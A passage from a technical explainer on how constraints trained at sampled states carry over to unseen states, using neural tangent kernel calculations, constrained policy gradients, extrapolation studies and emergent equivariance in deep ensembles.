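so each constrained state adds two-thirds of its similarity to the output at any other state. A near state, with similarity 0.8 to both, gets 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.8 × 2/3 = 1.07 and satisfies the constraint without any training there. A far state, with similarity 0.1 to both, gets 0.13. Its output has hardly moved from zero, and it violates the constraint by 0.77. The dividing line for states equally similar to both is a similarity of 0.675.

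The exponential in the formula determines which errors shrink fastest. An eigenvector of K(X, X) is a pattern of errors across the training states that shrinks without changing shape, by the factor exp(−ηλt), where λ is its eigenvalue. In the example, the pattern in which both outputs are too low by the same amount has an eigenvalue of 1.5. The pattern in which one is too low and the other equally too high has an eigenvalue of 0.5, so it takes three times as long to shrink by the same factor. If the two states had a similarity of 0.99, the eigenvalues would be 1.99 and 0.01, and the second pattern would take 199 times as long as the first.

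A rule that requires different outputs at two states that are nearly identical under the kernel is therefore among the last things the network learns. If training stops early, the rule will still fail at those states, even if both were in the training set. The same imbalance appears in real data. Jacot and colleagues computed the three leading eigenvalues for 512 images of handwritten digits and got 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The leading pattern is almost constant across the images, so it raises or lowers all the outputs together. Training removes error in this pattern about 42 times as fast as error in the next.

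### Interference from the task

A network with a constraint usually has something else to learn as well. Add a task state to the example, with a label of −1. Its similarity is 0.1 to each constrained state and 0.4 to the near state. Solving the three equations gives coefficients of 0.743 for each constrained state and −1.149 for the task state. The near state's output is now

0.8 × 0.743 + 0.8 × 0.743 − 0.4 × 1.149 = 0.73

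and it violates the constraint, while both constrained states stay at exactly 1. The task state pulls down the outputs at all the other states. At the constrained states the loss registers the drop, and training compensates by raising their coefficients from 0.667 to 0.743. The near state is not in the loss, so nothing makes up the rest of its drop. An engineer who monitors only the constrained states would see no change.

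The violation appears once the near state's similarity to the task state exceeds about 0.25. Training the constrained states to 1.17 instead of 1 would bring the near state back to 0.9, but finding that number requires knowing which unseen state is at risk of violation.

This calculation assumes that the network trains on all three states together. Reinforcement learning presents data in changing batches instead. St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2026), in *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation*, extended the formula to that case for networks that estimate future reward. They point out that the choice and order of the batches affect the final output even though the kernel never changes. Applying the formula in two stages to the example shows how much this can matter for a constraint:

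| Training | Constrained states | Near state | Task state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraints only | 1.00 | 1.07 | 0.13 |
| Constraints and task together | 1.00 | 0.73 | −1.00 |
| Constraints first, then task alone | 0.89 | 0.61 | −1.00 |
| Task first, then constraints alone | 1.00 | 0.77 | −0.85 |

If training on the task comes last, even the constrained states fall below 0.9. Their similarity to the task state is only 0.1, but that is enough because their margin was equally small. Training on the constraints last restores the constrained states but worsens performance on the task. The near state fails in either order.

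### Linear constraints can carry over exactly

Some constraints reach every state, however dissimilar. Suppose the network has several outputs. Jacot and colleagues showed that in the infinite-width limit all outputs have the same kernel, and that the kernel between different outputs is zero. The network then behaves like several single-output networks trained separately. If the outputs also start at zero, the prediction for output j is

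f_j(x) = Σ_i w_i(x) · y_ij

where y_ij is the label for output j at training state i, and the kernel weights w_i(x) are the same for every j.

Let a be a fixed list of coefficients, and suppose every label satisfies a · y = 0. With a = (1, 1, −1), for example, the third output should equal the sum of the other two. Then

a · f(x) = Σ_i w_i(x) · (a · y_i) = 0

at every state x. The individual predictions may be badly wrong far from the data, but they will still obey this equation. It also holds at every moment of training, because stopping early changes the kernel weights but not the zeros they multiply.

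*Implicitly Constrained Gaussian Process Regression for Monocular Non-Rigid Pose Estimation* (Salzmann and Urtasun, 2010) proves a corresponding result for Gaussian process regression, which predicts the output for a new input from that input's similarity to the training inputs. If the training examples satisfy a linear constraint, the average prediction does too. The application to trained networks and the exceptions below come from direct calculation with the formula, not from their paper.

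A nonzero constant breaks the result. If every label satisfies a · y = c, the same algebra gives

a · f(x) = c · Σ_i w_i(x)

which equals c only where the kernel weights sum to one. In the example with two constrained states, they sum to 1.07 at the near state and 0.13 at the far state. Outputs trained to sum to one would therefore sum to 1.07 and 0.13 there. Zero is special because the untrained network, whose outputs are all zero, already satisfies a · y = 0, and training only ever adds multiples of labels that satisfy it too. There is a simple repair. Pick any fixed list b with a · b = c, train the network on y − b, and add b back to its output. For three outputs that should sum to one, b could be one-third for each.

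Random initial outputs break even the case c = 0. The labels then contribute nothing to a · f(x), but the starting values leave a remainder:

a · f_∞(x) = a · f_0(x) − Σ_i w_i(x) · (a · f_0(x_i))

The two terms cancel at a training state but generally not elsewhere. Suppose two outputs should sum to zero. Before training, they sum to 0.2 at both constrained states, 0.3 at the near state and 0.5 at the far state. After training, they sum to zero at the constrained states, 0.3 − 1.07 × 0.2 = 0.09 at the near state and 0.5 − 0.13 × 0.2 = 0.47 at the far state.

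Jacot and colleagues describe this remainder as a Gaussian with mean zero that vanishes at the training data. Wherever its variance is not zero, the remainder is nonzero with probability one. This agrees with the unlearnability preprint for randomly initialised networks, although the violation may be small. Averaging 100 independently initialised networks cuts the typical remainder to a tenth. Subtracting the initial network's output from the trained network's output removes it, because the difference has the same gradients but starts at zero. This requires storing a second copy of the network.

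Finite width adds a further error because the effects of different outputs sharing hidden units do not cancel completely. Lee and colleagues report that a finite network's initial kernel differs from its infinite-width limit by order 1/√n, where n is the network's width.

The argument does not extend to nonlinear equations. The labels (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on the circle y₁² + y₂² = 1, but with kernel weights of one half each the prediction is (0.5, 0.5), which lies inside the circle. Salzmann and Urtasun handle quadratic constraints with a change of variables. The argument also fails for inequalities, because kernel weights can be negative. Suppose labels must be positive, and the two constrained states have labels 3 and 1. A state with similarity 0.1 to the first and 0.8 to the second has kernel weights of −0.4 and 1.0, so the prediction is −0.4 × 3 + 1.0 × 1 = −0.2.

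### Using the kernel to enforce constraints on a policy

The policy in reinforcement learning has no labels to fit. REINFORCE, one of the simplest methods, runs an episode and then updates the weights by

θ ← θ + α Σ_k G_k ∇ log π(a_k | s_k)

where G_k is the return, the discounted reward the agent collected after step k. Actions that preceded high returns become more likely.

Varga and colleagues worked out what this update does to the policy at other states. The gradient of log π is the gradient of π divided by π, so multiplying the update by the gradient at a state s₀ gives, for a small step,

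Δπ(a | s₀) ≈ α Σ_k K_π(s₀, a; s_k, a_k) · G_k / π(a_k | s_k)

Their Theorem 4 states this for gradient flow. K_π is the kernel of the probabilities after the softmax layer, so it links actions as well as states. A state that the agent did not visit has no return and contributes nothing to the sum, so its probabilities change only through its similarity to the visited states. Because of the division by π, an unlikely action has a larger effect when the agent does take it.

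The theorem requires a weaker assumption than the long formula at the start of this section. Varga and colleagues recompute the kernel after every episode, so the straight-line approximation needs to hold for only one update at a time, and the kernel may drift during training without invalidating the calculation.

They then run the calculation backwards to find the returns that the constrained states need. For equality constraints π(a_i | s_i) = c_i, let Δ be the list of gaps between the targets and the current probabilities. The unknown returns G_s solve

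K_ss D_s G_s = Δ − K_se D_e G_e

K_ss contains the similarities between constrained states, and K_se contains those between constrained and visited states. D_s and D_e contain the factors 1/π, and the kernel includes the step size. The last term is the change that the episode's data will cause, so the solution compensates for it in advance. In the worked example above, a correction like this kept the constrained states at 1 after the task state arrived.

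Varga and colleagues say the system has a unique solution because it has as many equations as unknowns, but a unique solution also requires K_ss to be invertible. K_ss is not invertible when there are only two actions and the probabilities of both are prescribed at one state. Raising the probability of pushing left lowers the probability of pushing right by the same amount, so the two equations are either redundant or inconsistent.

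For inequality constraints, the left-hand side of the equation only has to be at least as large as the right. Many sets of returns can satisfy this, and the method picks the one with the smallest sum of squares so that the constraints disturb learning as little as possible. This is a quadratic program, a standard optimisation problem with efficient solvers. If the constraints conflict, it has no solution, and the engineer must relax some of them.

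Each cycle of the algorithm runs an episode, computes its returns and the kernel, solves for the extra returns, and updates on the visited and constrained states together. To constrain a whole region, the method searches a list of points in it for the state where the policy deviates most from the rule, and constrains that state for the next update. An alternative version picks the point that needs the largest return. The constrained state can therefore change from episode to episode, but the search covers only the listed points.

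Suppose a policy pushes left with probability 0.5 at a constrained state and should do so with probability 0.95. If K_π = 1 and α = 0.01, each unit of return raises the probability by 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so closing the gap of 0.45 takes a return of 22.5. If the episode's own data would lower the probability by 0.05, the required return rises to 25.

The approximation is less accurate for a correction this large. With two actions, π = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the difference between the raw outputs. If z changes linearly with the weights, the update raises z from 0 to 1.8, and the probability reaches only 0.86. Repeating the calculation raises the probability to 0.93 and then 0.947. Because it approaches 0.95 from below, a target slightly above the bound is safer. Varga and colleagues acknowledge that large returns can make the actual change differ from the computed one. They measured a prediction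 error of about 0.05% at a learning rate of 0.001, but that run had no constraints and therefore no such large returns.

### Whether a grid of constrained states is enough

Kernel calculations can test the claim by Varga and colleagues that a finite grid of constraints is enough if the policy is smooth. Take two grid points on a line, train the output at both to 1 from an initial output of zero, and let the similarity between states a distance d apart be exp(−d²/2). This Gaussian kernel is not the NTK of an ordinary network, but the prediction has the same form and every function it produces is perfectly smooth. The output halfway between the grid points depends on their spacing:

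| Spacing | Output halfway |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.07 |
| 3 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.27 |

A constraint of f ≥ 0.9 holds at the midpoint for spacings up to about 2.4 and fails beyond that, although the function is equally smooth in both cases. Whether it holds depends on the spacing relative to the distance over which the kernel falls off. Even with fine spacing, other data can affect the function's value. In the earlier example, the near state had a similarity of 0.8 to two constrained states that both satisfied the rule, but the task state still lowered the function's value there to 0.73.

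The quadratic program makes this worse because it uses the smallest returns that satisfy the constraints. Where the episode's data alone would not satisfy a constraint, the solution tends to set the target at the bound itself. If a smooth policy has a probability of exactly 0.95 at a grid point, and the probability is rising in some direction there, it falls below 0.95 immediately in the opposite direction. Because the policy is smooth, the violation is small close to the grid point.

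A grid does suffice if the constraint at each point includes a large enough margin. Aubin-Frankowski and Szabó (2020), in *Hard Shape-Constrained Kernel Machines*, worked out how large for models built from a fixed kernel. Their starting point is an inequality that holds for any such function f:

|f(x) − f(s)| ≤ ‖f‖ · √(K(x, x) + K(s, s) − 2K(x, s))

The square root is a distance between the states x and s, as measured by the kernel, and the norm ‖f‖ measures the size of the function. For a linearised network that starts at zero, the same inequality holds with ‖f‖ replaced by the distance the weights have moved. The square root is then the distance between the gradient lists at x and s. The distance the weights have moved has the same role as the Lipschitz constant in the covering argument, with the advantage that an engineer can calculate it.

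Aubin-Frankowski and Szabó therefore replace f(x) ≥ 0.9 throughout a region with

f(s_m) ≥ 0.9 + η‖f‖

at each grid point s_m. Here η is the largest kernel distance between a grid point and any state it has to cover (not the learning rate). They prove that every function that meets this finite list of conditions satisfies the constraint throughout the region. Setting η to zero gives back the plain grid, which is looser than the original constraint. The method also covers constraints on slopes and curvature, such as requiring a function to rise everywhere. Comparing the lowest loss with and without the margins gives a limit on how far the solution can be from the ideal one, provided the loss is strongly convex.

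The guarantee can require large labels. In the example with the task state, the near state is a kernel distance of √(2 − 1.6) = 0.63 from each constrained state, and ‖f‖ is 1.62. The inequality therefore shows only that the near state's output is above 1 − 1.03 = −0.03, while the actual output is 0.73. Guaranteeing 0.9 at every state within that distance would require training both constrained states to about 3.9, because the norm grows with the labels. A label of 1.17 was enough to reach 0.9 at the near state alone.

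With the Gaussian kernel on a line, η is roughly half the grid spacing once the grid is fine. A finer grid therefore reduces the margin, but the number of points grows with the dimension, as in the covering argument. Varga and colleagues acknowledge this drawback.

The push-left rule's margin is no longer limited to 0.05 if the engineer writes the rule in terms of the raw outputs. The probability of pushing left is at least 0.95 exactly when the raw output for left exceeds the raw output for right by at least 2.94, and that difference has no upper limit.

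With margins added, a finite grid is enough to guarantee the constraint throughout the region it covers, but not beyond it. This holds for a model whose kernel stays fixed, and for a network to the extent that the linearised formula describes it. Aubin-Frankowski and Szabó restrict their constraints to bounded regions partly because some kernels make it impossible to satisfy them over unbounded ones. With a Gaussian kernel, every function in the class approaches zero at large distances, so no amount of training could keep f above 0.9 over an unbounded region.

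## States outside the region the data cover

With a Gaussian kernel, a network's output returns to its value before training when a state is far from the data. But the neural tangent kernel of an ordinary ReLU network grows with the size of the inputs, so the output tends to keep changing no matter how far a state is from the training set. Some experiments have instead found that outputs settle at a constant. A constraint can hold whether the output keeps changing or settles, but for different reasons.

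### Straight lines beyond the data

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, followed a network's output along a ray, meaning the states tv for a fixed direction v and a growing distance t from the origin. They proved that the output approaches a straight line:

f((t + h)v) − f(tv) → β_v · h

The slope β_v depends on the direction and on the training data. The network's actual slope comes within ε of β_v once t is of order 1/ε. The theorem assumes a two-layer ReLU network, squared loss and linearised training.

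A hidden unit computes max(0, w·x + b). Along a ray x = tv from the origin, where v has length 1, w·x + b changes sign at most once, and beyond that point the unit's output is either zero or a straight line in t. If the entries of w and b are standard normal draws, the share of units that switch beyond distance t is arctan(1/t)/π, which is 25% at t = 1, 3% at t = 10 and 0.3% at t = 100. Linearised training barely moves the switching points, so the trained network becomes linear along the ray at about the same rate.

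Every ReLU network becomes linear along a ray eventually, because it consists of finitely many linear pieces. What matters in practice is how soon. Xu and colleagues trained networks with two or four layers on curved functions such as quadratics and cosines, in over 2,000 combinations of data and training settings. For each one they picked 5,000 random directions, recorded predictions from the edge of the data out to a further ten times its range, and fitted a straight line. In more than 96% of cases the line accounted for over 99% of the variation. (A fit over so long a stretch can still hide a bend close to the edge.)

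The pattern is specific to ReLU and similar activations. In the same paper, networks with tanh units extrapolated well only when the target was also a tanh function. *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) describes an exception in which the growth is quadratic.

### What a straight line does to a constraint

Suppose an output must stay below 1. If it is 0.5 at the edge of the data and rises by 0.2 per unit of distance, the constraint holds for another 2.5 units, after which the output exceeds the limit by a growing amount. With a slope of −0.2, the output stays below 1 at every distance, but it would break a lower limit of 0 after 2.5 units. Both limits can hold at every distance only if the slope is exactly zero, and the training loss does not measure the slope beyond the data.

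In a softmax policy the straight lines are the raw outputs, and the probability depends on the difference between them. Take the push-left rule again, with a probability of 0.97 at the edge of the data. The table shows what happens if the difference between the raw outputs for left and right changes by 0.5 per unit:

| Units beyond the edge | Difference rising | Difference falling |
|---|---|---|
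| 1 | 0.982 | 0.951 |
| 5 | 0.997 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.9998 | 0.18 |
| 20 | 0.999999 | 0.001 |

In the falling case, the policy breaks the 0.95 bound after 1.06 units, and the violation then approaches 0.95, the largest possible. In the rising case, the policy satisfies the bound by a wider margin as distance grows. The probability settles between 0 and 1 only if the two raw outputs have the same slope. Policy training does not use squared loss, so the theorem's rate may not apply, but the raw outputs of a ReLU policy still become linear far enough from the data.

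Linear equations between outputs hold better far from the data. Where an equation a · y = 0 carries over exactly, as in the previous section, it holds along the whole ray even as the individual outputs grow. If the outputs should instead sum to one, the difference between their sum and one generally grows with distance. The error left by random initial outputs also generally grows, because the untrained network is linear far from the origin too.

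A network can also learn the right slope. Xu and colleagues proved that if the target is a linear function of the state and the training distribution includes states in every direction from the origin, a two-layer network in the linearised regime converges to that function everywhere as the number of training examples grows. Two well-chosen examples per input dimension are enough. A controller whose force must equal −2 times a velocity could in principle learn this rule for speeds far above any in training. In their experiments, however, errors were much larger when the training data had one input fixed at 0.1 or included only positive values of some inputs. The cart-pole rectangle described earlier also leaves out some directions, because its pole always leans left and is falling further left.

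### Drifting towards a constant answer

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, observed that as inputs became less familiar, their networks' outputs drifted towards the optimal constant solution, the single output that would give the lowest training loss if the network had to ignore its input. For squared loss this is the average label, and for cross-entropy it is the frequency of each class in the training data.

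The experiments used image and text networks trained on eight datasets with three different losses, and tested them on changed inputs, such as noisy photographs or sketches of the same objects. Each test set's unfamiliarity score measured how well a small, separately trained model could tell it apart from the training data, from 0.5 (indistinguishable) to 1 (always separable). Predictions generally came closer to the constant answer as the score rose, with all three losses.

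Kang and colleagues tested networks that predict both a value and its variance. On unfamiliar inputs the predicted variance rose, as the constant answer requires. This suggests that the outputs were not merely shrinking towards zero, which in a classifier looks much the same as growing uncertainty.

Their explanation is that, after training, the weight matrices respond mainly to a few directions in the space of internal features. Familiar inputs produce features that lie largely along those directions. The features of unfamiliar inputs overlap with them less, so the signal weakens from layer to layer until the bias terms, which do not depend on the input, dominate the output. Measurements on networks trained on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10 agreed with each step, and the biases alone produced an output close to the constant answer. The supporting theorem covers a simplified case, where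 the bias matches the constant answer only if the training examples closest to the decision boundary have about the same mix of labels as the whole dataset.

### When the constant answer obeys the rule

If training taught the policy to push left in half of its states and right in the other half, the constant it drifts toward is a 0.5 probability of pushing left, which is 0.45 below what the push-left rule requires. A filter for harmful requests would fail in the same way. If 5% of its training examples were harmful, it would assign a sufficiently unfamiliar request a 5% chance of harm, and with a threshold of 50% it would let the request through.

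Some constraints still hold when the network's outputs drift to a constant. With squared loss, that constant is the average label, which satisfies any linear bound or linear equation that every label satisfies. A limit of 1 therefore still holds, as does a requirement that outputs sum to one. A rule that two related inputs should get the same answer also holds, trivially, once the network gives every input the same answer. Constraints that require different outputs in different states fail once the drift to a constant is complete.

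An engineer can sometimes choose the loss so that the constant answer a network drifts towards on unfamiliar inputs is a cautious one. Kang and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 to predict the reward for each possible response: 1 for naming the right class, −4 for a wrong class and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, always naming the same one earns 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 on average. On unfamiliar images, the network's predictions therefore drift towards −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining. The network abstained more often as the images got noisier. An ordinary classifier almost never abstained, because abstaining was never the correct label in its training data. Across four datasets, the two earned similar rewards on familiar images, and the reward predictor earned more than the classifier as the images became less familiar.

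This drift is a useful default assumption, but it is not guaranteed. Kang and colleagues found that adversarial inputs did not produce it, and they say nobody has fully worked out when it can be relied on. Someone searching for a constraint violation would look for inputs that don't produce the drift.

### Whether the two findings conflict

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the experiments changed different things. Xu and colleagues made the input numbers larger, up to many times their range in training. Kang and colleagues mostly changed the content of images while the pixel values stayed in a similar range, and their theorem covers only inputs with a length of at most 1.

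A single network's output can shrink towards a constant as inputs of the same length become less familiar, and still grow linearly as an unfamiliar input gets longer. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. Suppose that for inputs of length 1, such a network outputs 4 in a familiar direction and 0.04 in an unfamiliar one. At this fixed length, the output shrinks towards zero as the inputs become less familiar. But along the unfamiliar direction, the output rises in proportion to the input's length. If the output is supposed to stay at or below 1, it exceeds that limit beyond length 25 and reaches 4 at length 100.

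The training regimes also differ. Kang and colleagues' mechanism works only if training concentrates the weight matrices on a few directions. This is a form of feature learning, so it cannot happen in linearised training.

Architecture also affects extrapolation. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) studied layer normalisation, a common operation that rescales the numbers inside a layer to have mean zero and standard deviation one. They proved that for infinitely wide, fully connected networks without it, there is a training set that makes the expected output grow without limit. Not every training set does this, because the contributions of different examples can cancel. Adding a single layer normalisation anywhere in such a network keeps the expected output bounded over the whole input space for any finite training set. Both theorems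 average over random initialisations and cover ReLU networks.

Their experiments with small networks were consistent with this. On one-dimensional data, the output of networks with two hidden layers of 128 units continued in a straight line beyond the training range, whereas adding one layer-normalisation layer made it level off. They also trained networks to predict a structural property of proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms, then tested them on larger proteins. The networks with layer normalisation accounted for 50% of the variation, compared with 31% for those without it, although both performed almost equally well on small proteins.

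A bounded output can still break a constraint. The formula that Ziomek and colleagues print for their bound grows with the square root of the largest label, which cannot be right, because doubling every label doubles the prediction. The norm inequality from the previous section gives a corrected version:

|E f(x)| ≤ max|y| · √(C · N / λ_min)

Here E is the average over random initialisations, C is the largest value of K(x, x), N is the number of training states, and λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of K(X, X). With C = 1, N = 1,000, labels no larger than 1 and λ_min = 0.001, the bound is 1,000. That rules out an infinite output but is too loose to show that an output stays below 1. Whether the bound holds also depends on how training selects the weights. Ziomek and colleagues show that, even with the normalisation, some weights that fit the training data perfectly give arbitrarily large outputs.

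When layer normalisation follows the first layer, the kernel for large inputs depends almost entirely on the angle between them. The network's output then levels off along each ray from the origin, but the value it reaches can differ from ray to ray, so layer normalisation alone does not produce Kang and colleagues' constant. A constraint may therefore hold far out on one ray and fail on another.

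Ziomek and colleagues give another reason why networks without normalisation might revert to a constant. With very many input dimensions, the kernel of a ReLU network is almost the same for all pairs of inputs that are short enough relative to the number of dimensions, so it barely distinguishes one unseen state from another. This argument does not clearly apply to standardised images, because their squared length is roughly equal to their number of pixel values. The shift in direction that Kang and colleagues measured seems the better explanation for images.

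### Distance to the nearest data point

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and cannot try anything out, so it matters in practice how far outside the data a network remains useful. The agent usually trains a Q function, a network that estimates the total future reward of taking an action in a given state. If the estimate is too high for an action missing from the recordings, the agent will prefer that action and cannot discover the mistake.

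Li, Zhan and colleagues (2022), in *When Data Geometry Meets Deep Function*, mapped the errors of Q functions in a toy task, a walk along a line from −10 to 10. The errors tended to be low inside the convex hull of the recorded state-action pairs and close to its boundary. Their theorem for linearised training concerns the nearest recorded point x′ to a new point x:

|Q(x) − Q(x′)| ≤ C₁ · (√(m · d) + 2d)

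Here d is the distance between the two points, m is the smaller of their lengths, and C₁ is an unspecified constant. The inequality limits how much the estimate changes between x′ and x. This limits the error at x only if the estimate at x′ is accurate and the true value changes little between the two points.

The hull affects the bound only indirectly, because a point inside it can be no further from the data than the data are spread out, while a point outside it can be any distance away. With recordings only at 0 and 10, the point 10.5 is outside the hull but only 0.5 from the nearest recording, so it has a tighter bound than the point 5, which is inside the hull but 5 from the nearest recording. Almost every new image falls outside the hull, so distance to the nearest example is the more useful measure for images.

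Because of the square root, a constraint needs a large margin at a recorded point for the inequality to guarantee it even a short distance away. With C₁ = 1 and m = 4, a margin of 0.05 guarantees a bound only up to a distance of about 0.0006. In the earlier covering argument, with a Lipschitz constant of 2, the same margin guaranteed it up to 0.025, about 40 times as far.

Li and colleagues used the result to motivate an algorithm called DOGE. It trains a second network to estimate how far an action lies from the recorded ones, and uses a Lagrange multiplier to keep the average distance below a threshold. The average is taken over recorded states, so this constraint is also trained only at sampled states. They tested DOGE on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, after deleting the recordings from two small areas on the route to the goal. Three established methods performed much worse with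 the recordings deleted, while DOGE stayed competitive. The deleted areas were close to the remaining recordings, so the test supports generalisation across small gaps in the data, but not to states far from it.

Ordinary distance also treats all directions alike, although a network may be far more reliable in some than in others. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) instead compares inputs by their parameter gradients, using a kernel accumulated throughout training rather than fixed at the start. It predicts failure where a new input depends on gradient directions that the training data did not use. A network trained on handwritten digits classified printed ones relatively well for 0 to 5 and 8, but poorly for 6, 7 and 9. Accuracy was higher where the printed digits' gradients were more similar to those of the training data.

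## Symmetry constraints: complete and partial coverage

A symmetry constraint, such as "same answer for the rotated image", can remain reliable far from the training states, unlike most constraints considered so far. If the training set contains every rotation of every training image, theory predicts that the average of many trained networks obeys the constraint exactly at all inputs, including images unlike any in training. If one class of images lacks one pose, this guarantee no longer holds, and ordinary networks do much worse on the missing pose.

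### Orbits, invariance and equivariance

The transformations form a group, meaning that applying two in a row gives another member of the group and that each can be undone. The four rotations of an image by multiples of 90° form the group C₄, and k evenly spaced rotations form C_k. The orbit of an input is the set of all versions the group produces from it, so the orbit of a photograph of a shoe under C₄ contains four versions.

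A function f is invariant if f(gx) = f(x) for every input x and every transformation g in the group. It is equivariant if f(gx) = g f(x), so the output transforms along with the input. A network that names the fruit in a photograph should be invariant to rotation, while one that outlines the fruit should be equivariant, because the outline has to turn with the photograph.

Full data augmentation adds the whole orbit of every training example to the training set, with the labels transformed to match. The network still gets no labels for inputs outside those orbits.

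### Why complete coverage reaches every input

Gerken and Kessel (2024), in *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles*, proved that full augmentation nevertheless makes an ensemble equivariant at every input and at every moment of training. An ensemble here means the average output over all random initial weights. The proof assumes infinitely wide networks, squared loss and a finite group, and it starts from the neural tangent kernel formula. Random initial outputs average to zero, so for the ensemble the formula reduces to

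f̄_t(x) = K(x, X) A_t Y, with A_t = K(X, X)⁻¹ (I − exp(−ηK(X, X)t))

For a fully connected network and an invariance constraint, the proof has three steps.

First, the kernel does not change when both of its inputs undergo the same transformation: K(gx, gx′) = K(x, x′). The first layer's kernel is the dot product of the two images, which stays the same under a quarter-turn because the pixels of both images are rearranged in the same way. Each later layer's kernel depends only on the kernels of the layer before it, so it has the same property.

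Second, after augmentation, the transformation only reorders the data. For example, rotating every image in a set that already contains all the rotations gives the same set in a different order. If the matrix Π carries out this reordering, then K(gx, X) = K(x, X)Π, and Π commutes with K(X, X).

Third, the reordering passes through the rest of the formula. A_t is built entirely from K(X, X), so Π commutes with it too, and

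f̄_t(gx) = K(x, X) Π A_t Y = K(x, X) A_t Π Y = K(x, X) A_t Y = f̄_t(x)

The second-to-last equality holds because all versions of an example have the same label, so reordering the versions leaves the list of labels unchanged. The argument doesn't depend on any property of x, so it holds however far x is from the data.

In an invented example, training sets an ensemble's output to 1 for a picture p and its mirror image p′, whose similarity to each other is 0.2. A new picture q has similarity 0.6 to p and 0.1 to p′. By the first step, its mirror image q′ has similarity 0.1 to p and 0.6 to p′. Each training picture gets a coefficient of 1/1.2 = 0.83, so the ensemble's output is (0.6 + 0.1) × 0.83 = 0.58 for both q and q′. Without p′ in the training set, the output would be 0.6 for q and 0.1 for q′. Including p′ makes the outputs for q and q′ equal, but it doesn't guarantee that 0.58 is a good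 answer for q.

A single network in the ensemble does not obey the constraint, because its random initial outputs leave a remainder. Suppose one network starts with outputs of 0.3 at p, −0.1 at p′, 0.5 at q and −0.2 at q′. After training, it outputs exactly 1 at p and p′, but 0.90 at q and 0.45 at q′. Subtracting the initial network's output should remove this remainder, as it did for linear constraints between outputs. At finite width, it should do so only approximately, because the kernel of one randomly initialised network is not exactly symmetric.

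Gerken and Kessel's general theorem also covers equivariance, convolutional layers and some networks that operate on graphs.

### How closely real ensembles follow the theorem

A real ensemble has a finite number of members, each of finite width. For infinitely wide networks, Gerken and Kessel give a number of members M that is enough to bring the average at a given input within δ of its exact value, with probability 1 − ε:

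M > −(2Σ/δ²) · ln(√π · ε)

Here Σ is the variance of the output across members. If Σ is 1, about 485 members are enough to get within 0.1 with 95% probability. Getting within 0.01 takes a hundred times as many.

They tested the prediction on the Ising model, a physics model in which each site of a grid has a spin of +1 or −1 and the energy depends on whether neighbouring spins agree. A quarter-turn of the grid leaves the energy unchanged. They trained ensembles of 100 to 10,000 fully connected networks to predict the energy of a 5 × 5 grid, using all four rotations of every training example. To get unfamiliar inputs, they replaced the spins with random numbers with a standard deviation of 20. On these inputs, the predictions of individual networks varied across the four rotations by 82% of a typical energy. For large ensembles of wide networks, the figure was about 0.8%. Averaging 10,000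 independent networks should shrink random deviations a hundredfold, so the ensembles' finite size could account for nearly all of the 0.8%.

In another experiment, they trained convolutional networks on FashionMNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, and tested them on MNIST's handwritten digits. The measure was the number of images in an orbit that received the same label as the unrotated image. The count includes the unrotated image itself, so for C₄ it runs from 1 to 4. All four methods used roughly the same number of parameters:

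| Method | C₄ (max. 4) | C₈ (max. 8) | C₁₆ (max. 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation, ensemble of 100 | 3.85 | 7.72 | 15.24 |
| Augmentation, no ensemble | 3.41 | 6.73 | 12.77 |
| Equivariant architecture | 4.00 | 7.71 | 15.08 |
| Rotating each input to a standard pose first | 4.00 | 7.45 | 12.41 |

The equivariant architecture's built-in symmetry is only approximate for C₈ and C₁₆. A rotation by 45 degrees does not map a square grid of pixels onto itself, so software has to interpolate between pixels, which breaks the symmetry slightly. The ensemble matched the equivariant architecture for these groups but not for C₄, where the built-in symmetry is exact.

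These groups contain only some of the possible rotations. Gerken and Kessel also prove that an ensemble trained on a finite subgroup of a continuous group deviates from full invariance by at most ε · C(x), where ε measures the largest gap between the rotations used in training and C(x) depends on the input. For an input that is a point in the plane, ε is 0.77 with 4 rotations and 0.20 with 16. A small rotation can change a finely detailed image much more than it changes a point, so the bound may be looser for such images. In the experiment, more than 90% of random rotations left the ensemble's label unchanged after training with 16 rotations.

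The last test used microscope images of human colorectal tissue in nine classes. A network that gives every input the same label would look invariant, so the researchers constructed artificial inputs on which the untrained ensemble made confident and varied predictions. Even ensembles of 5 networks labelled rotated versions of these inputs more consistently than their individual members did, and the difference was larger with 20 networks.

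### The same result without infinitely wide networks

Nordenfors and Flinth (2024), in *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation*, proved the result without the kernel. Their argument is about the symmetry of the weights and applies to networks of any width.

A hidden unit in the first layer computes a weighted sum of the pixels. Rotating the image gives the same sum as leaving the image alone and rotating the unit's weights the opposite way. A network therefore gives the same output at a rotated image as a second network, with counter-rotated weights, gives at the original image. If the initial weights are drawn at random from a distribution that is symmetric under rotation, both networks are equally likely starting points. Full augmentation gives them the same loss, so they remain rotated versions of each other throughout gradient descent. Averaging over all starting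 points then gives the same output at the original and rotated images.

In the mirror example, the network that outputs 0.90 at q and 0.45 at q′ has a counterpart that outputs 0.45 at q and 0.90 at q′. Their average output is 0.675 at both pictures.

The theorem holds for finite learning rates and for any loss that treats transformed input-output pairs alike. It also holds for random augmentation, in which each training batch contains randomly chosen rotations instead of whole orbits. The paths then match only in their probabilities, but this is enough for the average. The group can also be continuous, such as all rotations in space, as long as it is compact (roughly, closed and bounded).

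In place of infinite width, Nordenfors and Flinth make two main assumptions:

- The distribution of the initial weights must be unchanged by the transformation. Independent draws from a normal distribution usually satisfy this.
- Transforming any weights that the architecture allows must give weights that it also allows.

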